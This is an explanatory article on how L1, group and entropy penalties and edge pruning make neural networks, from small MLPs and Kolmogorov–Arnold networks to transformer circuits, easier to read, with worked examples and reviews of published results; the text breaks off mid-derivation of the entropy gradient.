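# Sparsity Penalties and Edge Pruning for Making Neural Networks Inspectable

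## What does it mean to read a neural network from its connections?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on numerical settings that are adjusted during training, and a large network has billions of them. Sparsity penalties and pruning both reduce the number of connections between units. A sparsity penalty penalises connections during training, so that many of them shrink towards zero, and pruning removes the ones that matter least. Engineers first pruned networks to make them smaller and faster, and the classic methods date from the early 1990s. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, later adopted pruning in the hope that a person could read a network with few enough connections.

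Someone reading a small neural network from its connections tries to explain what each connection contributes. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the online journal Distill, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its assembly instructions. The weights determine everything the network does, but nobody wrote them for a human reader. When a network has millions of connections, nobody can explain each one by hand.

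### A small network as a graph

Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, five hidden nodes and one output. A node is a unit that holds a number, and an edge is a connection from one node to another. In an ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) each edge carries a single number, its weight. A hidden node multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its edge, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

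$$h_j = \sigma(w_{j1}x + w_{j2}y + b_j)$$

Values move only forward, from input to output, so this kind of network is called "feedforward". A node's fan-in is the number of edges entering it, and its fan-out is the number leaving it. Each hidden node here has a fan-in of two and a fan-out of one.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a number called the loss, for instance the average squared gap between the network's output and the right answer over a set of examples. A penalty is an extra term in that sum:

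$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets its strength. Adding it to the training loss shrinks weights that do little for the predictions. A penalty alone rarely produces the final graph of connections, so pruning usually follows.

The network has 2 × 5 edges into the hidden nodes and 5 × 1 out of them, 15 in all. A path from input to output picks one input and one hidden node, so there are 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 paths. With a single hidden node, 3 edges and 2 paths remain. Edge counts add up from layer to layer while path counts multiply, so depth makes things much worse:

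| Nodes per layer | Edges | Input-output paths |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2, 5, 5, 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 2, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 65 | 250 |

To see how $x$ affects the output of the 2-5-1 network, a reader has to follow five paths, and their effects may cancel each other. The 2-1-1 network has only one path from $x$ to the output.

### Networks with functions on their edges

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has a learned curve on each edge where an MLP has a single weight, and its nodes do nothing except add. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced the modern design. The value of node $j$ in layer $l+1$ is

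$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

where $\phi_{l,j,i}$ is the function on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. Each function is the sum of a fixed smooth curve and a spline, which is a flexible curve built from polynomial pieces that meet at grid points. Training adjusts the shape of the spline. With $G$ grid intervals per edge, a 2-5-1 KAN has 15 functions and roughly $15G$ parameters, where an MLP of the same shape has 15 weights and a few biases.

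The name comes from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain is a combination of addition and functions of one variable. With two inputs the combination has five terms:

$$f(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} g_j\big(u_j(x) + v_j(y)\big)$$

Each $u_j$, $v_j$ and $g_j$ is a function of one variable, so this is a 2-5-1 graph with a function on each of its 15 edges. But these functions can be very jagged, even fractal, so machine-learning researchers long regarded the theorem as useless in practice. Liu and colleagues allowed any number of layers of any width instead of the fixed shape, and reasoned that the functions people care about in science are mostly smooth and have a simple structure.

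"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" trains a 2-5-1 KAN on $f(x,y) = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ with a sparsity penalty. Four of the five hidden nodes looked useless after training and were pruned. The three remaining edges carried a sine, a square and an exponential, so a user can write down the formula from them.

Kucherenko and Shah (2026), in *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, reran the example with their own code. The network shrank from 195 parameters to 51, and after retraining its test error fell from 0.00421 to 0.00277. The counts work out at 13 parameters per edge before pruning and 17 after, so the smaller network also had more flexible curves, which may explain some of the improvement. Their second example, the product $xy$, is a cleaner comparison because the count per edge stays at 17. Two hidden nodes survived pruning, and after retraining the test error fell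 from 0.0072 to 0.0005.

Two hidden nodes are enough to compute a product. Kucherenko and Shah point to the identity $xy = ((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2)/4$, which needs one hidden node for the sum and one for the difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *KAN*, found a network that instead used $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$, which also fits on two hidden nodes. So a pruned graph shows one way of computing a function, and another training run may well produce a different one.

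### Pruning, masks and ablation

Pruning removes chosen edges or nodes from a network by setting them to zero. The network before pruning is called the dense model. A mask is a list with a one for each edge to keep and a zero for each edge to remove. Multiplying the weights by the mask switches off the edges marked zero but leaves the original weights stored, so a researcher can try a mask and then undo it.

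Cutting some edges can leave others with no effect on the output. Suppose someone cuts four of the five edges that lead into the output of the 2-5-1 network. Eleven edges remain, but eight of them lead to hidden nodes that no longer connect to the output. The other three lie on a path from input to output. These edges and their nodes are the active graph, which is what a reader has to understand. One person could report "11 of 15 edges kept" and another "3 of 15" for the same network.

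Ablation means replacing the value of a node or edge in a network and observing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the average value over many inputs, or the value from some other input (interchange ablation). The choice can change the result. If a node holds a value near 10 whatever the input, setting it to zero shifts everything downstream and may wreck the output, even though the node carries no information about the input. Replacing it with its average would change almost nothing. But a node that is always either −1 or +1 may average 0, a value that the later layers never received in training. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer interchange ablation, citing the argument that zeros and averages both take a model too far from values that can really occur.

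### What counts as an edge

In an MLP an edge is one weight, while in a KAN it is a whole function with perhaps a dozen or two parameters. An edge in a language model can also be one weight. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) counts every nonzero entry of a weight matrix as an edge, in language models trained with most weights held at zero. Much of the research on language models uses a far coarser edge, though, and understanding it requires some background on the transformer, the architecture that language models use.

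A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers transform the list at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that an early component's output stays in the total unless something later cancels it, so it can feed directly into a component many layers on. Multiplying together the earlier component's output matrix and the later one's input matrix gives "virtual weights" that link the pair, although these weights aren't stored in the model's files.

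Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out as

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\right)$$

where $y_0$ is the initial list for the token and $y_j$ is the output of component $j$. Each term in the sum is an edge into component $i$. Cutting the edge from $j$ to $i$ means replacing $y_j$ in this one sum and leaving it alone everywhere else.

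Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 such edges in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. That is several thousand parameters per edge, and each edge carries a list of numbers. A graph of 50 edges between components can therefore omit much of what happens inside its nodes, and a statement like "1% of edges survive" means little unless the reader knows which kind of edge the author counted.

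### The whole network or one behaviour

The active graph of a pruned KAN accounts for the network's output on every input. For language models, researchers usually explain only part of the network's behaviour. *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. In work on language models, "circuit" has come to mean a subset of nodes or edges that reproduces one behaviour when the researcher ablates the rest. Conmy and colleagues note that others had explained very small models on all of their training data, but in 2023 they judged this intractable for language models, so they studied single behaviours.

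GPT-2 Small tends to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The search algorithm ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges for this behaviour, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. The remaining edges serve other behaviours, and a search on a different behaviour would keep a different set. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, gives the general rule that an edge is kept if interfering with it lowers the score on the chosen behaviour. A circuit therefore depends on the behaviour, the example sentences and the score, as well as on the model.

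### Sparse weights and sparse activations

"Sparse" means mostly zero, and people use it to describe both weights and activations (the values that nodes hold while the network processes an input). A zero weight removes a connection for every input, whereas a node with zero activation on one input may have a nonzero activation on the next.

A network can have sparse weights without sparse activations, or the reverse. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, while 1 activation in 4 is allowed to be. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features and leaves the model's own weights as dense as before. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on any given input, but their weights still count as dense because nearly all of them are nonzero. Sparse weights give a reader fewer possible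 influences on a node to consider, and sparse activations reduce how many of those influenced it on a particular input.

### Why few edges need not mean clear nodes

Even a node with two edges in and one edge out can be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "is red" or "is inside a quotation") than it has neurons. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, there are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

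Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a model to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but rare features are seldom present together, so the interference causes little error.

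The pentagon arrangement makes a network hard to read from its connections. If the two dimensions are two neurons, at most one of the five feature directions can be perpendicular to a given neuron's axis, so each neuron responds to at least four features. Deleting edges around such a neuron does not separate those features.

Early evidence on whether sparsity helps with this was mixed. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Toward Transparent AI*, cite one study that found the remaining neurons easier to interpret after compression and another that found no gain from pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and checked the rule on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse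 models, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short rule that held up, though a weight with two distinct functions could fail this test and still be understandable.

### Two tests for a reduced network

Accuracy is a weak check on whether the reduced network does the same thing as the original. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on as many as 10% of inputs, and a network retrained after pruning may reach its old accuracy by a different method. A stricter check is to compare the outputs themselves. Bhaskar and colleagues measure how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and treat a small distance as a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the circuit matches what the full model computes. Gao and colleagues ablate everything except the circuit to test whether the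 circuit is enough for the task, then ablate only the circuit to test whether the model can do the task without it.

The other test is whether a person understands the reduced network better. A faithful circuit may still be hard to follow, and a simple graph may compute something that the original network never did. Counting the surviving edges is an easy way to measure readability. Gao and colleagues use edge counts as their main measure, but they warn that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, since even their small circuits contain nodes that take part in other tasks.

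## How do L1 and group penalties remove connections?

Counting the edges that remain only makes sense if the others are exactly zero. Most penalties on weights never produce exact zeros, but the L1 penalty can, as the case of a single weight shows.

### One weight

Suppose the prediction loss alone would put a weight $w$ at some value $a$, and that this loss rises like a parabola on either side of $a$. With an L1 penalty the total is

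$$\tfrac12(w-a)^2+\lambda|w|$$

Where $w$ is positive, the slope of the total is $w-a+\lambda$, which reaches zero at $w=a-\lambda$. That point is positive only if $a>\lambda$. Where $w$ is negative, the slope is $w-a-\lambda$, which reaches zero at $w=a+\lambda$, and that point is negative only if $a<-\lambda$. If $a$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the total rises in both directions from zero, so the best value of $w$ is zero itself. One formula covers every case:

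$$w^*=\operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. With $\lambda=0.3$, a weight with $a=0.8$ ends up at 0.5, and a weight with $a=0.2$ ends up at exactly 0.

If we replace the L1 penalty with a squared one (L2), $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the minimum moves to $a/(1+\lambda)$, so the same two weights end up at about 0.62 and 0.15. No value of $\lambda$ makes either weight zero, because the slope of the squared penalty, $\lambda w$, shrinks along with the weight. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at $\lambda$ until the weight reaches zero. In linear regression, the L1 penalty is called "lasso" and the squared penalty "ridge". People who train neural networks usually call the squared penalty weight decay.

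In a real network $a$ isn't fixed, because the best value of one weight depends on all the others. But a weight still stays at zero as long as moving it away would lower the prediction loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit of weight.

### Why training needs an extra step

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight a small step down the slope of the loss. With an L1 penalty, it almost never makes a weight exactly zero. Suppose $a=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.3$, so that the best weight is zero, and the step size is 0.1. At $w=0.005$ the slope is 0.105, so one step takes the weight to −0.0055. The slope there is −0.5055, so the next step takes it up to 0.045. Over the next four steps it falls to −0.0048, and the cycle repeats. A count of nonzero weights would therefore still include this edge.

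The standard remedy is proximal gradient descent, which *Lasso Regularized Neural Networks* (Allerbo, 2020) describes for several penalties. Each update takes a gradient step on the prediction loss alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold equal to the step size times $\lambda$, which is 0.03 in the example. The first gradient step moves the weight from 0.005 to 0.0245, and thresholding sets it to zero. The next gradient step moves it to 0.02, and thresholding sets it back to zero, where it stays.

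A cruder option is to train with ordinary gradient descent and then zero every weight below some cutoff. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Weight Factorization* that this gives a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than their own method, so a badly chosen cutoff isn't the only problem. In their method, they write each weight as a product $w=uv$ and put a squared penalty on both factors. For a given $w$, the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ is smallest when $|u|=|v|=\sqrt{|w|}$, where it equals the L1 penalty $\lambda|w|$. The new problem is smooth, and they prove that it has the same minima as the L1 problem. After training, the user multiplies the factors to recover each weight.

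The method is sensitive to the learning rate (the step size of training). In one small network with four factors per weight, a high rate left 99.4% of the weights at zero. With a rate that was too low, the network reached the same accuracy on new data but did not become sparse.

### Removing a whole group

A group penalty adds $\lambda$ times the length of a vector of weights, $\|w\|=\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots}$, to the loss. Statisticians call it the group lasso. If the prediction loss alone would put the vector at $a$, the total is

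$$\tfrac12\|w-a\|^2+\lambda\|w\|$$

Among all vectors of a given length $t$, the closest one to $a$ points in the same direction as $a$. So only the length remains to be found, and it minimises $\tfrac12(t-\|a\|)^2+\lambda t$ with $t$ at least zero. That is the problem for one weight again, and its solution is $t=\max(\|a\|-\lambda,0)$. Hence

$$w^*=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{\|a\|}\right)a$$

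The weight vector (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. The group penalty sets both weights to zero at $\lambda=0.5$ and halves them to (0.15, 0.2) at $\lambda=0.25$. At $\lambda=0.35$, it shrinks them to (0.09, 0.12) and keeps both edges, whereas an L1 penalty on the separate weights gives (0, 0.05), removing one edge and nearly removing the other. The two penalties are the same when the group contains a single weight.

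Squaring the length would turn the penalty back into weight decay. For the same total weight, the length is smaller when the weights in a group are similar in size. For example, (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71, while (1, 0) has length 1. Within a surviving group, the penalty therefore favours spreading weight over many edges, the opposite of what entropy penalties do.

What disappears from the graph depends on how the user forms the groups. Write the first layer of the 2-5-1 network as a matrix with a row for each hidden node and a column for each input:

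| Group | Edges in the 2-5-1 network | Effect when the group is zero |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden node's incoming weights (a row) | 2 | The node holds the same value for every input |
| A hidden node's outgoing weights | 1 | The output no longer depends on the node |
| An input's weights (a column) | 5 | The network ignores that input |

A node with no incoming weights still passes on a constant, $\sigma(b_j)$ times its outgoing weight. The user can add that constant to the output bias and delete the node. If the outgoing weight is zero instead, the two incoming edges may keep nonzero weights, but they are no longer part of the active graph.

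Large groups are also harder to remove than small ones at the same $\lambda$, because many small weights together form a longer vector. For example, a hundred weights of 0.01 form a vector of length 0.1, ten times the length of a single such weight. A common correction is to multiply $\lambda$ by the square root of the number of weights in the group.

### Networks that select their inputs

Biologists often have thousands of measurements, such as gene activities, on a few hundred people, and want to know which measurements matter. Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, penalise each input's column $\theta_j$ with a mixture called the sparse group lasso:

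$$(1-\alpha)\|\theta_j\|_1+\alpha\|\theta_j\|_2$$

Here $\|\theta_j\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\|\theta_j\|_2$ is the length. The group part removes whole inputs, and the L1 part removes some of the edges from the inputs that remain. Later layers get only a mild squared penalty. After each gradient step, the algorithm soft-thresholds the individual weights and then shrinks each column as a group. For example, with a threshold of 0.2 for each part, soft thresholding changes the column (0.1, 0.6) to (0, 0.4). Group shrinkage then changes it to (0, 0.2), so the input keeps one of its two edges.

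Feng and Simon varied the strengths of the L1 and group penalties in a simulation with 250 observations and 50 inputs, of which six mattered. The networks predicted well when either penalty was strong and the other weak. The best error was nearly the same with a strong group penalty (0.009) as with a strong L1 penalty (0.010), but the L1-heavy networks left a larger share of their weight on irrelevant inputs.

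They also proved that the extra error from having many candidate inputs grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, so going from 100 to 10,000 doubles it. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution to the penalised problem, but their algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope is zero. They acknowledge this gap and leave it unresolved.

Another way to remove an input is to tie all its edges to a single weight. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct connection $\theta_j$ from each input to the output, which skips the hidden layers. They put the L1 penalty on these skip weights alone and add a constraint:

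$$|W_{jk}|\le M|\theta_j|\quad\text{for every hidden node }k$$

where $W_{jk}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden node $k$. If $M=10$ and $\theta_j=0.05$, no edge from input $j$ into the hidden layer can exceed 0.5. Once $\theta_j$ reaches zero, all of them must be zero. Setting $M=0$ leaves only the skip connections, which gives the ordinary linear lasso. An input whose effect is purely nonlinear still needs a nonzero skip weight, but the rest of the network can cancel the unwanted linear part.

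Training starts from a dense network and raises $\lambda$ in small steps, each time continuing from the previous solution, until no inputs are left. This produces a series of networks, from dense to empty, with about as much computation as training one. Lemhadri and colleagues also tried going from sparse to dense, but found that training got stuck in solutions that predicted worse.

They tested the method on the Boston housing data, adding 13 inputs of pure noise to the 13 real ones. Test error was lowest when the method selected 13 inputs, 12 of them real. On a dataset of protein levels in mice, about 35 proteins were enough for the highest accuracy.

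### Rescaling a hidden node

The penalty on a network is not determined by the function that the network computes. A hidden node with the common ReLU nonlinearity, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for any positive $c$. So multiplying its incoming weight $w$ and its bias $b$ by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weight $v$ by $c$, changes nothing in the output:

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\sigma(cwx+cb)=v\,\sigma(wx+b)$$

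An L1 penalty on both weights does change, to $c|w|+|v|/c$ (leaving the bias unpenalised). This is smallest at $c=\sqrt{|v|/|w|}$, where it equals

$$2\sqrt{|w||v|}$$

For example, weights of 4 and 1 have a total L1 penalty of 5. With $c=\tfrac12$ they become 2 and 2, and the penalty falls to 4. Training can make this change without affecting any prediction, so an L1 penalty on both layers amounts to a square-root penalty on the product $|w||v|$. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) proves a more general version for other powers of the weights.

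For a hidden node with input weight $w$ and output weight $v$, the product $|w||v|$ measures how strongly the node affects the output. Two nodes with a product of 1 each have a total L1 penalty of at least 4, but a single node with a product of 2 can have a penalty as low as about 2.8. L1 on both layers therefore pushes the network towards fewer hidden nodes. It also makes it hard to restore a node that was removed by mistake. Ignoring the bias, when both weights are near zero, the node's benefit is proportional to $wv$, which is far smaller than the penalty on $|w|+|v|$. Once both weights reach zero, small steps can't restore the node, however useful it would be.

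Weight decay behaves differently under the same rescaling. The smallest value of $\tfrac12(w^2+v^2)$ over all rescaled copies is $|w||v|$, or $\|w\|\|v\|$ for a node with several edges. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, show that every solution of the weight-decay problem reaches this minimum, so each ReLU node's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. They then rescale a network with one hidden layer so that every incoming vector has length 1, which turns the penalty into the sum of the lengths $\|v_k\|$, a group lasso on the outgoing weights. Weight decay can therefore remove whole hidden nodes from a ReLU network, even though it never zeroes a weight in a linear model.

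How strongly the penalty favors networks with few nodes depends on whether it includes the biases. In a network with one input, each ReLU node adds a kink to the output curve, where the slope changes by $|w||v|$. Without the biases, the penalty is the sum of these changes. One kink of size 2 then adds as much as two kinks of size 1, so solutions with more nodes than necessary can have the same penalty. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) show for such networks that including the biases multiplies the contribution of a kink at position $x$ by $\sqrt{1+x^2}$. Among curves that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest penalty is then unique and has few kinks.

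The theory describes the minimum, but gradient descent on a squared penalty only moves weights towards zero without reaching it. *PathProx* (2022) avoids this by penalising the product $\|w\|\|v\|$ directly and training with proximal steps.

Rescaling also makes cutoffs on single weights unreliable. A cutoff of 1.5 would delete the outgoing edge of the node with weights 4 and 1, but keep both edges of its rescaled copy with weights 2 and 2. Both versions have the same product of weights along each path from input to output. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses these path products to find the smallest value of a per-node penalty over all rescaled copies of a network. Computing this minimum takes only one forward pass, even though the number of paths multiplies with depth.

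### Shrinkage of the surviving weights

Soft thresholding also shrinks the weights it keeps, reducing the magnitude of each by $\lambda$. In the one-weight example, the weight that should have been 0.8 came out at 0.5, which makes the predictions worse. The simplest fix is to refit the network by holding the removed edges at zero and training the remaining weights again without the penalty. This returns the weight in the example to 0.8.

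The adaptive lasso gives each weight its own penalty strength, $\lambda/|\hat a|^\gamma$, where $\hat a$ is an initial estimate of the weight, usually from ridge regression, and $\gamma$ is a positive number. If the initial estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.06$, the thresholds are 0.075 and 0.3. The small weight goes to zero, as it would with a uniform threshold of 0.3, but the large one shrinks only to 0.725 instead of 0.5.

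Allerbo compared the plain and adaptive lasso on UK air-pollution data with 11 inputs. The network had one hidden layer, so its output was a sum of functions, each depending only on the inputs still connected to a given set of hidden nodes. With the plain lasso, the most complicated function had nine inputs, which makes it very hard to plot or discuss. With the adaptive lasso, it had three, which is few enough to do both. The adaptive version predicted as well as a model whose functions experts had chosen by hand.

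An L0 penalty counts the nonzero edges regardless of their size, so it wouldn't shrink the edges that remain. Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly, so researchers train on-off gates instead.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other. The network then depends only on the sum of their weights, say $w_1+w_2=1$. The splits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) all predict equally well and all have an L1 penalty of 1. If one copy is slightly noisier in the training sample, the penalty tends to remove it, and in another sample it may remove the other. A group penalty on the columns has the same problem, because it is also the same for every split of a fixed total between the two columns. So an input with no edge may still be related to the output, because the network may have kept another input that carries the same information.

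Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much LassoNet's choice of inputs varies between training runs in *Adversarial LassoNet*. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs that both runs selected divided by the number that at least one selected. The index was 0.66 on the mouse protein data and 0.456 on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours partly reveal the label during training. Two selections of equal size with those values would share about 80% and 63% of their inputs, respectively. The runs differed in their random starting weights, so the choice can change even when the data stay the same.

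Huang and colleagues then trained the network partly on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that most increases its error, assuming that misleading inputs are more sensitive to such shifts. The index rose to 0.71 on the protein data and 0.519 on the digits. The new method also kept more of the protein inputs (37.6% against 34.8%), which by itself raises the overlap, but on the digits the two methods kept nearly the same number. By the same conversion, two runs on the digits still differed in about 32% of their selected inputs.

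### The choice of λ

With $a=0.8$ and $a=0.2$, both weights survive at $\lambda=0.1$, one survives at 0.3 and neither survives at 0.9. The user's choice of $\lambda$ therefore partly determines the graph that a reader sees. Users normally pick the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on held-out data, but this doesn't necessarily select the right inputs. In the Boston housing test, the best-predicting network included one noise input and left out a real one.

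Held-out data can also be scarce. For a lung-cancer screening task, Huang and colleagues had 87 samples with 1,264 measurements each, and set aside a tenth of the samples to choose the settings. With about nine samples, one error shifts the measured accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

The penalty on a weight also depends on the units of its input. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the numbers 100 times larger, so the same function needs a weight 100 times smaller, and the penalty on it falls by the same factor. Users therefore normally put all inputs on a common scale before training.

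### Penalising rows and columns together

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, put group penalties on both the rows and the columns of a matrix. Their method, DeepIn, multiplies the $d$ inputs $X$ by a $d\times d$ matrix $B$ and feeds the result to an ordinary network $g$, giving the output $g(BX)$. Each row of $B$ defines one weighted sum of the inputs, so a zero row removes that sum. Each column holds all the weights of one input, so a zero column removes that input. If a 3 × 3 matrix loses one row and one column, four of its nine edges are left. An L1 penalty on the weights of $g$ and a penalty on its depth trim the rest of the network.

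A theorem in the paper states that DeepIn is "selection consistent", meaning that as the sample grows, the probability approaches 1 that it finds the correct numbers of weighted sums, of inputs and of nonzero weights in $g$. The correct numbers are the smallest with which the network can approximate the true function as well as its architecture allows. The definition compares only these counts, so a network with the correct counts but the wrong inputs would also satisfy it.

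The theorem has several conditions:

- The penalties must be strong enough to outweigh the small gain in fit that a redundant parameter can bring, but they must also stay within a range set by the network's approximation error.
- Every row, column and weight that belongs in the smallest network must be larger than a constant times $\lambda$ times the total number of parameters in that network.
- The number of candidate inputs may grow exponentially with a power of the sample size, but not faster.

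The condition on size is demanding, and Tan and colleagues themselves argue that single variables often have weak effects. The theorem also applies only to the exact minimum of the penalised loss. They trained their networks with ordinary gradient steps and set any row, column or weight below a cutoff to zero, so the theorem doesn't directly cover those networks.

They compared DeepIn with LassoNet and two other selection methods. GCRNet uses a group penalty that levels off for large groups, which reduces shrinkage, and DFS adds a special layer that selects inputs. In one simulation the output depended on five weighted sums of the inputs, which is the structure DeepIn assumes. There were 200 inputs, and the reported counts imply that half of them mattered. Each cell gives the share of relevant inputs kept, followed by the share of irrelevant inputs kept, averaged over 50 runs:

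| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIn | 96%, 1% | 91%, 9% | 96%, 6% |
| LassoNet | 86%, 21% | 97%, 58% | 82%, 20% |
| GCRNet | 93%, 38% | 96%, 82% | 93%, 47% |
| DFS | 68%, 35% | 75%, 45% | 73%, 38% |

DeepIn kept far fewer irrelevant inputs at every level of correlation. At 0.1, LassoNet and GCRNet found more of the relevant inputs, but only by keeping most of the irrelevant ones too. LassoNet kept about 155 inputs at that level and about 105 at the other two, so the choice of $\lambda$ probably explains part of its uneven results. A correlation of 0.2 is mild, so these results are little guide to how the methods handle inputs that are nearly copies of each other.

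DeepIn's results on real data were mixed. On gene data from 295 people in an Alzheimer's study, its relative prediction error was 0.416, compared with 0.610 for LassoNet and 0.431 for a plain network with no selection. DeepIn's lead over the plain network is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. It also kept 139 of the 192 genes on average, and only 64 genes were kept in all the repeated runs. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, DeepIn's accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 88.7% for the plain network and 84.1% for LassoNet, but it used 716 of the 784 pixels.

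DeepIn did best on a dataset of 52,397 blog posts with 280 inputs, where the task was to predict how many comments a post would get. Its error was 0.363, against 0.424 for the plain network and 0.492 for LassoNet. DeepIn and LassoNet both kept just over 30 inputs, and DeepIn combined its inputs into 11 weighted sums. A person reading that network would still have to go through up to about 340 weights before reaching the layers of $g$.

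## What do entropy penalties on fan-in and fan-out add?

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. It is zero when one part has the whole total and highest when all parts are equal. An entropy penalty therefore favours splitting a total unevenly between edges, whereas an L1 penalty is the same for any split and a group penalty favours an even one. People who train Kolmogorov–Arnold networks add an entropy penalty to the L1 penalty so that importance collects on a few edges.

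### The penalty for a KAN layer

A KAN edge carries a function instead of a weight, so Liu and colleagues first had to define how large an edge is. They take the average absolute value of the function's output over $N$ data points, and add these up over the edges of a layer:

$$|\phi|_1=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\big|\phi(x^{(s)})\big|,\qquad |\Phi|_1=\sum_{i,j}|\phi_{ij}|_1$$

Dividing an edge's size by the layer total gives its share, $p_{ij}=|\phi_{ij}|_1/|\Phi|_1$. The layer entropy is

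$$S(\Phi)=-\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

and the full training loss adds up both terms over all layers $l$:

$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Big(\mu_1\sum_l|\Phi_l|_1+\mu_2\sum_l S(\Phi_l)\Big)$$

$\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are usually both 1. With natural logarithms, $n$ equal edges have entropy $S=\log n$, so $e^S$ can be read as an effective number of edges. Three edges of sizes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, or about 2.5 effective edges.

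Making every edge in a layer ten times larger leaves the shares and the entropy unchanged but raises the L1 term tenfold. So the entropy term only affects how importance is divided among the edges, and the L1 term shrinks them.

### Why L1 alone left duplicate edges

Liu and colleagues found that an L1 penalty alone was not enough for KANs. A network trained without the entropy term on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, which needs only three edges, contained many duplicate functions. The evidence is drawings of networks trained on this one function, but some arithmetic explains the result.

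Write $u=\sin(\pi x)+y^2$. The smallest KAN computes $u$ at one hidden node and then applies the exponential. A network with two hidden nodes can compute $u/2$ at each of them and get the same output:

$$\tfrac12e^{2(u/2)}+\tfrac12e^{2(u/2)}=e^u$$

Each layer now has twice as many edges, and each function is half as large. The predictions and each layer's L1 total are unchanged, so neither the prediction loss nor the L1 penalty favours merging the two nodes. However, each layer's entropy is higher by $\log 2\approx0.69$.

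### How the entropy term moves the edges

Let $a_k$ be the size of edge $k$, $p_k$ its share and $T$ the layer total. Differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k}=\frac{-\log p_k-S}{T}$$

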